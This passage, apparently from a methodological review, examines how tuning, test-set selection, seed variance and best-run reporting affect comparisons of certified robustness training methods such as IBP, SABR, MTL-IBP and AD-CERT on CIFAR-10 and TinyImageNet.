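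It is harder to separate the effect of tuning from that of the corrected code. Mao and colleagues argue that the two can't be fully separated, because the correction made w tunable. They give one example, IBP on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, where the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The new code gave 93.18% with the published settings and 93.80% with tuned settings, so tuning accounted for 0.62 of the 0.70 percentage points gained.

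Kaulen and colleagues tested their own code in a similar way by retraining published configurations and scoring the resulting networks with a fast verifier. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, standard accuracy was 80.04% against the published 80.11%, and certified accuracy was 50.09% against 51.35%. They call the differences negligible, which is a little generous at 8/255, where certified accuracy was 2.31 points below the published value. Still, the check suggests that their code alone doesn't explain why their tuned networks did better than earlier ones.

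A single setting can have a large effect. In CTBench, changing only the strength of L1 regularisation moved IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 between 54.11% and 55.99%. At 8/255, adding the weakest L1 penalty in the grid lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36%. This 0.92-point drop is seven times the gap between IBP and MTL-IBP at that radius, so a researcher could make either method look better by tuning this setting for that method alone.

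### Why one network per method can mislead

Most certified training methods have a setting that shifts the balance between standard and certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP it is α, the weight of the IBP loss. Lowering α from a high value at first improves both, because the network is less tightly constrained. Past a certain point, standard accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy falls sharply, because the network becomes too hard to verify. Whoever tunes the method then has to decide how much certified accuracy to give up for higher standard accuracy.

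Papers differ in how they weigh standard accuracy against certified accuracy when tuning. Mao and colleagues aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in standard accuracy as a bonus. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the researchers who introduced MTL-IBP tuned for the sum of the two, and most other papers don't disclose their objective. Two methods with similar trade-off curves can therefore appear to differ because their designers chose different points on them.

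Kaulen and colleagues compare methods through Pareto dominance instead. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and strictly better on at least one. Four networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 illustrate this (accuracies in per cent):

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, from CTBench | 67.60 | 57.11 |
| CROWN-IBP, from Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 | 60.94 |
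| MTL-IBP, from Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| SABR, from Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 | 64.44 |

The newer CROWN-IBP network dominates the CTBench one, with standard accuracy 8.73 points higher and certified accuracy 3.83 points higher. The MTL-IBP and SABR networks form the Pareto front of the four. Both dominate the two CROWN-IBP networks, but neither dominates the other, because SABR is 0.28 points higher on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP is 0.10 points higher on certified accuracy.

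### How the 2026 search works

Finding a front takes many training runs, so Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose which configurations to try. The search begins with ten random configurations. It then fits two statistical models to the results, one for each kind of accuracy. The models predict how an untried configuration would do and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then trains the configuration expected to improve the front most, updates the models and repeats.

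It measures improvement by hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of the region that the front dominates. A network with 80% standard and 60% certified accuracy covers a rectangle of area 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Adding a network with 70% standard and 65% certified accuracy adds a strip of area 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. A network with 75% and 58% would add no area, because the first network dominates it.

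For each method and setting, Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials with different random seeds and merged the resulting fronts. They set minimum accuracies to avoid spending trials on useless extremes. At 2/255, for example, a network needed at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy to count.

During the search, they estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, because branch and bound on every trial would have taken too long. They then verified the networks on the resulting front with α,β-CROWN. If the front had more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly identical results and verified one from each group. The search can therefore miss networks that do well only under branch and bound, as many MTL-IBP and SABR networks do at 2/255.

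The search covered 12 to 14 settings per method. It included several that CTBench had fixed, such as the learning rate, the optimiser, and the lengths of clean training and ramp-up, and it varied the relative weights of the ordinary and certified losses over a much wider range. It started without any published configuration, so no method benefited from knowing which settings had worked before.

### What the fronts show

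The table compares CTBench with one network per method from the new fronts. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Setting | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
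| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The newer network dominates the one from CTBench in 10 of the 12 rows. The exceptions are SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. For MTL-IBP, the CTBench network is slightly better on both measures. Some of the newer networks' gains in certified accuracy are very small, such as 0.06 points for CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet.

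SABR on TinyImageNet improves the most, gaining 10.03 points of standard accuracy and 7.90 points of certified accuracy. The main reason seems to be the size of the small box. Mao and colleagues used a box with 0.4 times the radius of the full ball and had only considered making it larger. The new network used 0.002 times the radius, which brings SABR close to adversarial training.

Independent experiments support the higher figure. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, retrained SABR and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet with different code and a different verifier. SABR averaged 41.13% standard and 26.46% certified accuracy over four runs, and MTL-IBP averaged 41.20% and 26.37%. In CTBench, which was designed to correct under-tuning, MTL-IBP had led SABR by 6.77 points of certified accuracy. That lead now seems to come mostly from under-tuning SABR.

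A wider search might find better networks than the new settings produce, because the ratio for SABR and the α of 0.001 for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet are at or near the lowest values that Kaulen and colleagues allowed.

CROWN-IBP's 3.83-point improvement at 2/255 has at least two causes. One is the weight given to the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues tried weights of at most 30% and chose zero for CROWN-IBP, whereas in the new CROWN-IBP network the weight was 85% at the start of ramp-up and more than 50% at the end. Another is loss fusion, which Mao and colleagues used for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 but Kaulen and colleagues did not, so the gain can't all count as evidence of poor tuning.

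#### Different strengths at small radii

SABR and MTL-IBP make up the whole combined front at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, one SABR network reaches 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, which dominates an MTL-IBP network at 81.54% and 62.82%. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 64.61% against 64.49% for SABR, a difference of only 12 images.

The contrast is clearer on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.81 points above SABR's, while SABR reaches standard accuracies of up to 42.27%. However, MTL-IBP's front consists of just two networks, with standard accuracies of 39.75% and 39.80%, so it doesn't show how well MTL-IBP could do if tuned for higher standard accuracy.

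The older methods remain well behind at these radii. The best method's certified accuracy is 8.62 points above IBP's best at 2/255 and 8.85 points above it on TinyImageNet, slightly more than in CTBench. Kaulen and colleagues say in their abstract that earlier advances are less pronounced than assumed, but in their conclusion they limit this to larger radii and say that progress at small radii was greater than people had thought.

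#### Near-equality at 8/255

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Their highest certified accuracies are within one percentage point of each other: 35.74% for MTL-IBP, 35.35% for IBP, 34.96% for SABR and 34.78% for CROWN-IBP. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at the end of the front where standard accuracy is highest. One IBP network has a standard accuracy of 62.20% and a certified accuracy of 28.33%.

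Kaulen and colleagues found an IBP network with 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, almost the same as the 52.38% and 35.13% published for SABR. This weakens the case for SABR at this radius, since its main advantage over IBP had been higher standard accuracy. With new tuning, SABR regains its lead in standard accuracy, reaching 54.93% with 34.96% certified accuracy, but the original comparison had mostly measured how well each method was tuned.

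### Tuning on the test images

Both benchmarks choose settings by how well the networks do on a set of images, then report results on the same images, as is common in this field. After hundreds of trials, some networks will score well partly by luck, because their mistakes happen to fall outside this set. Since the benchmarks keep the networks that score best, the reported accuracy is probably higher than the accuracy on new images would be.

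Kaulen and colleagues call tuning on the test set clearly problematic and say they did it to stay comparable with earlier work. To measure its effect, they repeated their CIFAR-10 searches using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the selected networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated those tuned on the validation set for every method, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

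Less training data may explain part of the drop. If the networks in this experiment trained only on the remaining 40,000 images, they had 20% less data than the others. Prach and Lampert estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds five points of certified accuracy, which would make the loss about 1.6 points. This is only a rough guide, since their estimate comes from research on ℓ2 robustness. Retraining the selected configurations on all 50,000 images before testing them would show how much of the drop came from choosing settings on the test set.

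Test-set tuning distorts a comparison most when some methods get more trials than others. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 trials, so all had the same number of chances to find a network that scored well by chance. But when they compare their best networks with results from the original papers, which mostly used manual tuning, their larger search gives them an advantage unrelated to better settings. The comparison with CTBench is more even because its grid search used up to 250 evaluations. Kaulen and colleagues didn't repeat the check on TinyImageNet, where they report the largest gains.

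### Equal tuning, unequal computation

CTBench gives every method the same number of epochs in each setting, and the 2026 study also gives every method the same number of trials. Neither equalises GPU time. At 2/255, MTL-IBP used roughly two and a half to three times as much as IBP.

Unequal search time doesn't change the ranking for some pairs of methods. At 2/255, the search for SABR took less time than the search for CROWN-IBP, yet the SABR network in the table is better on both measures. Giving both methods equal GPU time could only increase SABR's advantage.

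Neither benchmark tests what IBP would achieve with MTL-IBP's budget. The experiments by De Palma and those on AD-CERT don't either, so the evidence is indirect. Extra trials would probably add little. Between 50 and 100 trials per seed, the hypervolume of IBP's front at 2/255 grew only from 0.397 to 0.399, while MTL-IBP's reached 0.482 (both measured with the fast verifiers). Longer training doesn't look promising either, since plain IBP showed no visible benefit from 2,000 epochs instead of 160 in the earlier experiments at 8/255.

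A wider network might be a better use of the time. The IBP search on the wide CNN-7 took less time than the MTL-IBP search on the standard one. But Kaulen and colleagues compared widths separately for each method, and didn't compare a wide IBP network with a standard MTL-IBP network. Width alone seems unlikely to close a gap of more than eight points at 2/255. At 8/255, where the best certified accuracies of the two methods differ by 0.39 points, the extra time could easily change which method ranks first.

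Comparing figures across the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of better tuning. At 8/255, the CTBench networks trained for 240 epochs with batches of 128 images, or about 94,000 weight updates. The newer networks trained for 260 epochs with batches of 512, or about 25,000 updates. The benchmarks also differ in the number of attack restarts, the handling of batch normalisation and the final verifier. Larger batches tend to hurt certified training, so they can't explain why the newer networks were mostly better.

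### How a new method uses the benchmark

AD-CERT, the method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher, is one example of how researchers use CTBench. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* implements it in the CTBench code with the same network and schedules, but takes the older methods' accuracies from the CTBench paper instead of rerunning them. It verifies AD-CERT with α,β-CROWN, while the older methods were verified with MN-BaB. Mao and colleagues released their trained networks, so running α,β-CROWN on those would have removed this difference without retraining.

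AD-CERT's closest rival is De Palma's CC-Dist, which also uses a teacher. AD-CERT matches the teacher's class probabilities, while CC-Dist matches the values in the network's last hidden layer and also applies interval bounds to them. The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Its last column shows the network with the highest certified accuracy from the 2026 fronts, which is an MTL-IBP network in every setting.

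| Setting | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, quoted | CC-Dist, rerun for the AD-CERT paper | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Compared with the quoted figures, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all three settings, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy in all three, so neither method is better on both measures. At 8/255, the paper also quotes a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, an ℓ∞-distance network. SortNet's 4.55-point lead over AD-CERT is far larger than any difference between training methods on CNN-7 at that radius.

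The 2026 search found networks with higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, so AD-CERT's claim to the best result no longer holds there. The search's MTL-IBP network has certified accuracy 2.48 points higher than AD-CERT's and standard accuracy only 0.31 points lower. The re-tuned SABR network is better on both measures, with 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT still has slightly higher certified accuracy than the re-tuned networks.

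It is also unclear how much of AD-CERT's TinyImageNet result comes from the teacher. AD-CERT's final configuration used an α of 0.005, a w of 0.9 and an attack radius twice the usual size. For MTL-IBP on this dataset, Mao and colleagues tried no α below 0.01 and didn't enlarge the attack radius. With w at 0.7, the value used for MTL-IBP in CTBench, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 27.68%, almost the same as MTL-IBP's 27.73%. Its standard accuracy was still 5.41 points higher, but Kaulen and colleagues raised MTL-IBP's standard accuracy by several points without a teacher, using a smaller α and a larger attack radius.

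The rerun of CC-Dist was meant to be the fairest comparison because both methods used the same code, teacher and verifier. AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy grows in this rerun to 5.40 points at 2/255, 1.05 at 8/255 and 4.11 on TinyImageNet. But CC-Dist also had to use the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 4.80 points below the quoted figure. The paper acknowledges that more tuning might narrow the gap. It suggests that the teacher is the main remaining difference from the original CC-Dist setup, but switching between four teachers at 8/255 changed CC-Dist's certified accuracy by only 1.06 points.

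De Palma's test of CC-Dist avoids most of these problems. CC-Dist adds a teacher to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, so De Palma retrained CC-IBP in the same code and ran each method six times. At 2/255, adding the teacher raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about a point and certified accuracy hardly changed. An equivalent test of AD-CERT would retrain MTL-IBP with the same search over α, w and attack radius. The AD-CERT paper retrains MTL-IBP at 8/255, where AD-CERT's average certified accuracy is 0.73 points higher, but relies on the CTBench figures for 2/255 and TinyImageNet.

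## Repeated runs and the size of a meaningful difference

Many gaps between methods are small. At 8/255, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 0.13 points in CTBench, and AD-CERT leads the best quoted ReLU networks by 0.31 to 0.48 points. Gaps of this size can arise by chance, because the test set is a sample of possible images and training the same method with another random seed gives a different network. Testing on more images reduces the uncertainty from the sample, and training more networks reduces the uncertainty from the seed.

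### The finite test set

Suppose a verifier would fail on 65% of all images of the kind found in CIFAR-10. A test set of n = 10,000 images won't give exactly 65%. The typical deviation, or sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.65 × 0.35/10,000) ≈ 0.0048, or 0.48 points

For a network with a true verified error of 65%, the sampling error on a test set of 10,000 images is about 0.48 points. (Statistics textbooks call this the standard error, which is unrelated to a classifier's standard error.) About 95% of such test sets would give a verified error between 64.1% and 65.9%. The sampling error is also about 0.48 points for a verified error of 36%, typical of the best networks at 2/255, and 0.40 points for 80% on TinyImageNet. Halving the sampling error would take four times as many images.

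If two networks were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the sampling error of the gap between them would be √2 times as large as for one network, or 0.67 points. The gap would have to exceed about 1.3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Paired tests

Researchers nearly always test both networks on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison. An image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for the other, so a test set with unusually many hard images raises both errors. A paired test ignores the images on which the networks agree. The counts below are invented to illustrate the test.

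| | B certified | B not certified |
|---|---|---|
| A certified | 3,000 | 500 |
| A not certified | 420 | 6,080 |

Network A has a verified error of 65.0% and network B 65.8%. If we treat the results as if they came from separate test sets, the 0.8-point gap is only 1.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time.

The paired version, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 920 images that exactly one network certified. If the networks were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to favour A or B. With b images favouring A and c favouring B, the test statistic is

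z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (500 − 420)/√920 ≈ 2.6

A value this far from zero would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 0.8-point gap is weak evidence in the unpaired calculation but fairly strong evidence in the paired one.

Pairing helps in practice because real networks certify many of the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks certified each CIFAR-10 test image. Their counts imply that an average pair disagreed on about 1,120 images at 8/255, compared with about 4,500 if the networks had failed independently. The sampling error of the gap in certified accuracy is √1,120/10,000, or 0.33 points, half the unpaired value. At 2/255, an average pair disagreed on about 1,510 images, which gives 0.39 points.

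MTL-IBP's lead over IBP at 8/255 is 13 images. This would be significant in a paired test at the 5% level only if the two networks disagreed on about 40 images or fewer, which is very unlikely given the average. The 842-image lead at 2/255 would be significant regardless of how many images the networks disagreed on.

A paired test requires a list of which images each network certified, but papers usually print only the totals. Publishing the list would take almost no effort, since the verifier has already produced it. The test assumes that nobody used the images to choose settings, but both re-tuned benchmarks used them for that purpose. The test also compares two particular networks, so it can't establish that one training method is better than another.

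### The spread between seeds

The random seed sets the initial weights, the order of the training images, the random crops and flips, and the starting points of attacks. Kaulen and colleagues point out that two runs with the same seed can still differ noticeably, because training on GPUs is not fully deterministic.

The best measurements of run-to-run variation for CNN-7 come from Shi and colleagues. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their improved IBP had a mean verified error of 65.58% with a standard deviation of 0.32 points, and the best run reached 65.03%. In their tests of individual remedies, the standard deviation ranged from 0.10 to 0.49 points across the 16 combinations of remedies and schedules, and pooling all 80 runs also gives 0.32 points.

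Mao and colleagues list results over three seeds in an appendix. The table compares the certified accuracy (in per cent) from these runs with the single-seed results in their main table.

| Method | 2/255, main result | 2/255, three seeds | 8/255, main result | 8/255, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
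| SABR | 63.61 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 61.27 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 64.21 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

At 8/255, STAPS ranks fifth in the main results but first on the three-seed averages. The five averages other than CROWN-IBP's lie within 0.43 points of one another, so their order means very little. At 2/255, the large gap between the older and newer methods remains, but MTL-IBP's lead over STAPS shrinks from 0.20 points to 0.04.

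The main result is higher than the average in 9 of these 12 cases, and in 4 of 6 on TinyImageNet. One likely reason is that the researchers tuned each method with one fixed seed, and so favoured settings that happened to suit that seed.

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured value. The difference between 0.09 for TAPS and 0.68 for IBP may therefore be mostly due to chance. Averaging the variances across the six methods gives a steadier estimate of 0.42 points at 2/255 and 0.35 at 8/255, close to the value from the 80 runs.

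Mao and colleagues say that most of their improvements over published results exceed three standard deviations. In their tables, this holds for 15 of 30 comparisons, including those on handwritten digits, and for none of the six at 8/255. The test is harsh, though, because it compares an average with a published figure that was usually the best of several runs.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation s between seeds, and researchers train each one k times. If the methods are equally good, the gap between their averages will stay below

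1.96 × s × √(2/k)

about 95% of the time. With s = 0.32, this threshold is 0.89 points for single runs, 0.51 for three runs each, 0.40 for five and 0.28 for ten.

By this measure, the 1.43-point lead of improved IBP over plain IBP on CNN-7, with five runs each, is well established. The 0.92-point gain in certified accuracy that De Palma measured at 2/255 from adding a teacher, with six runs per method, is also well established. Establishing the 0.16-point difference between the published IBP and SABR results at 8/255 would take about 31 runs of each method.

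Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed when training each method with three seeds. This threshold is about right for averages of three runs, but they mostly compare single runs. With s = 0.32, two equally good methods would differ by more than 0.5 points in about 27% of single-run comparisons. The threshold still rules out the smallest gaps, and their main findings on TinyImageNet are many times larger than the threshold.

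They also retrained the networks on their Pareto fronts with three seeds. When the results were averaged over the seeds, some configurations dominated others, so the set no longer formed a front. The search had trained each configuration only once, which let lucky ones onto the front and kept unlucky ones off it. Training every configuration several times during the search would reduce this problem, but they considered that it would take too much compute.

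Running more seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the test set, because every run is scored on the same 10,000 images. A result that holds over 50 seeds could still depend partly on which images are in the test set.

### A report of much larger variance

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a spread many times larger. They trained ten small four-layer residual networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They did the same for a second task, detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars.

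| Task | Radius | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The digit networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP, SABR and LipNeXt. They found no confidence intervals in any, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. Because that improvement is smaller than the largest standard deviation on either task, they conclude that results in the field are likely unconvincing.

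That conclusion doesn't carry over to the CNN-7 benchmarks, because the experiment used ordinary training. The loss didn't reward robustness or ease of verification, so the seed could change both without affecting accuracy. The radii were also far smaller than the usual 0.1 and 0.3 for digits, and Le and Cao chose them to cover the range where certification falls from common to rare. In that range, a slight change in how much perturbation a network tolerates can change whether many images are certified.

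Results from certified training vary much less on the same dataset. For the digit networks in CTBench, the standard deviation over three seeds was between 0.03 and 0.21 points, less than a hundredth of the 28.9 points above. Whether an improvement is meaningful depends on the spread of the methods being compared.

Using only 100 images also adds sampling error, about 5 points when the certified share is near 50%. That could account for much of the variation on the Mars task, but it can't account for the variation on digits. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the networks that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For the Mars images, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83.

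Splitting the test set like this would also be useful for CNN-7. If the seeds that do best on 5,000 images do no better than average on the other 5,000, the differences between seeds come mainly from the choice of images. The verifier has already checked every image, so the split would need no computation beyond the runs themselves.

Le and Cao advise researchers to report confidence intervals and to verify networks on large, varied sets of images not used in training. This is good advice for the CIFAR-10 benchmarks too. The spread there is much smaller, but many claimed improvements are smaller than that spread.

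### Reporting the best run

Shi and colleagues report both the average and the best of their runs. They say they include the best because earlier papers did not repeat the runs behind their main results. But the best of several runs has a lower error, on average, than a single run of the same method.

For results that follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is expected to lie 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. With the measured mean and spread, that is

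65.58 − 1.16 × 0.32 ≈ 65.21%

The actual best result, 65.03%, was somewhat better than this. Five runs would do at least that well by chance about one time in five. The table shows the expected best result and the training time for different numbers of runs, at 2.6 GPU-hours per run.

| Runs | Expected best verified error (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.58 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 65.40 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 65.31 | 7.9 |
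| 5 | 65.21 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 65.09 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 64.98 | 52.8 |

Comparing the best of five runs with a single run of another method is therefore unfair. If the two methods were identical, the one with five runs would still win five times out of six, by 0.37 points on average. The single runs in CTBench are at a similar disadvantage against the published best-of-three figures. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the published figure was the best of five.

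Even when each method gets the same number of runs, comparing their best runs favours methods with more variable results. Comparing averages avoids this. In the three-seed results at 8/255, SABR's average certified accuracy is 0.26 points below MTL-IBP's, but its standard deviation is 0.62 points, compared with 0.18 for MTL-IBP. If those estimates were exact, the expected best of three runs would be 35.49% for SABR and 35.38% for MTL-IBP, which reverses their order.

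Using the best run is defensible in practice. A robustness proof applies to one set of weights, so someone who needs a network can train five and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after seeing the results. Choosing the network on separate validation images and reporting its error on the test set would answer much of that objection.

If a paper reports the average error over several runs, it should report the compute for one run, since that is the error someone who trains once can expect. If it reports the best error, it should include the compute for training and verifying every network it chose from. Verification adds little when it uses plain interval bounds, but verifying a single MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took 75 GPU-hours in CTBench, so verifying five to choose the best would take about 375.

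### 65.03% against 65.08%

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, improved IBP reached a verified error of 65.03%. The closest published result at the time among ordinary convolutional networks was 65.08%, which Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) reported in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* for CROWN-IBP with the ParamRamp activation. The two results differ by five of the 10,000 test images.

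No paired test could make this five-image gap convincing. Even if the networks disagreed on only five images and improved IBP did better on all of them, a result this one-sided would occur by chance 6% of the time. If they disagreed on about 1,120 images, like an average pair in CTBench, a gap of five or more would occur by chance almost 90% of the time.

The two figures were also selected differently. Improved IBP's 65.03% is the best of five runs. ParamRamp's 65.08% is the lowest of three results for variants of the method, and Lyu and colleagues list neither repeated runs nor a spread. Improved IBP's average is 65.58%, which puts ParamRamp ahead by half a point, but that lead isn't convincing either. If both methods have the same spread, a gap of that size between an average of five runs and a single run would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time.

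The two results also came from different verifiers. The ParamRamp network's verified error was 65.19% with plain interval bounds, the verifier used for improved IBP. Using the same verifier therefore widens the gap between the published figures from 0.05 to 0.16 points, which is still far too small to matter. Each method would need about 315 runs for a gap of 0.05 points between averages to stand out from the seed spread. At the estimated 153 GPU-hours per run, the ParamRamp runs alone would take more than five years on one GPU.

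The difference in GPU time is much clearer. The estimate for ParamRamp is 58 times the GPU time of one run of improved IBP and about 12 times that of all five. This estimate is uncertain, partly because it includes an overhead that Lyu and colleagues measured on handwritten digits, although they say the overhead on CIFAR-10 was similar. But even if each of the 3,200 epochs had taken only as long as a plain IBP epoch on CNN-7, the ParamRamp run would have needed about 49 GPU-hours, which is 18 times as many as one run of improved IBP and nearly four times as many as all five.

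Shi and colleagues describe the verified errors as comparable and stress the shorter schedule, which is a fair reading of the evidence. But the saving applies only to the published training runs. Neither paper includes a ParamRamp network trained for 160 epochs, so it is unknown how much of the longer schedule that method needs.
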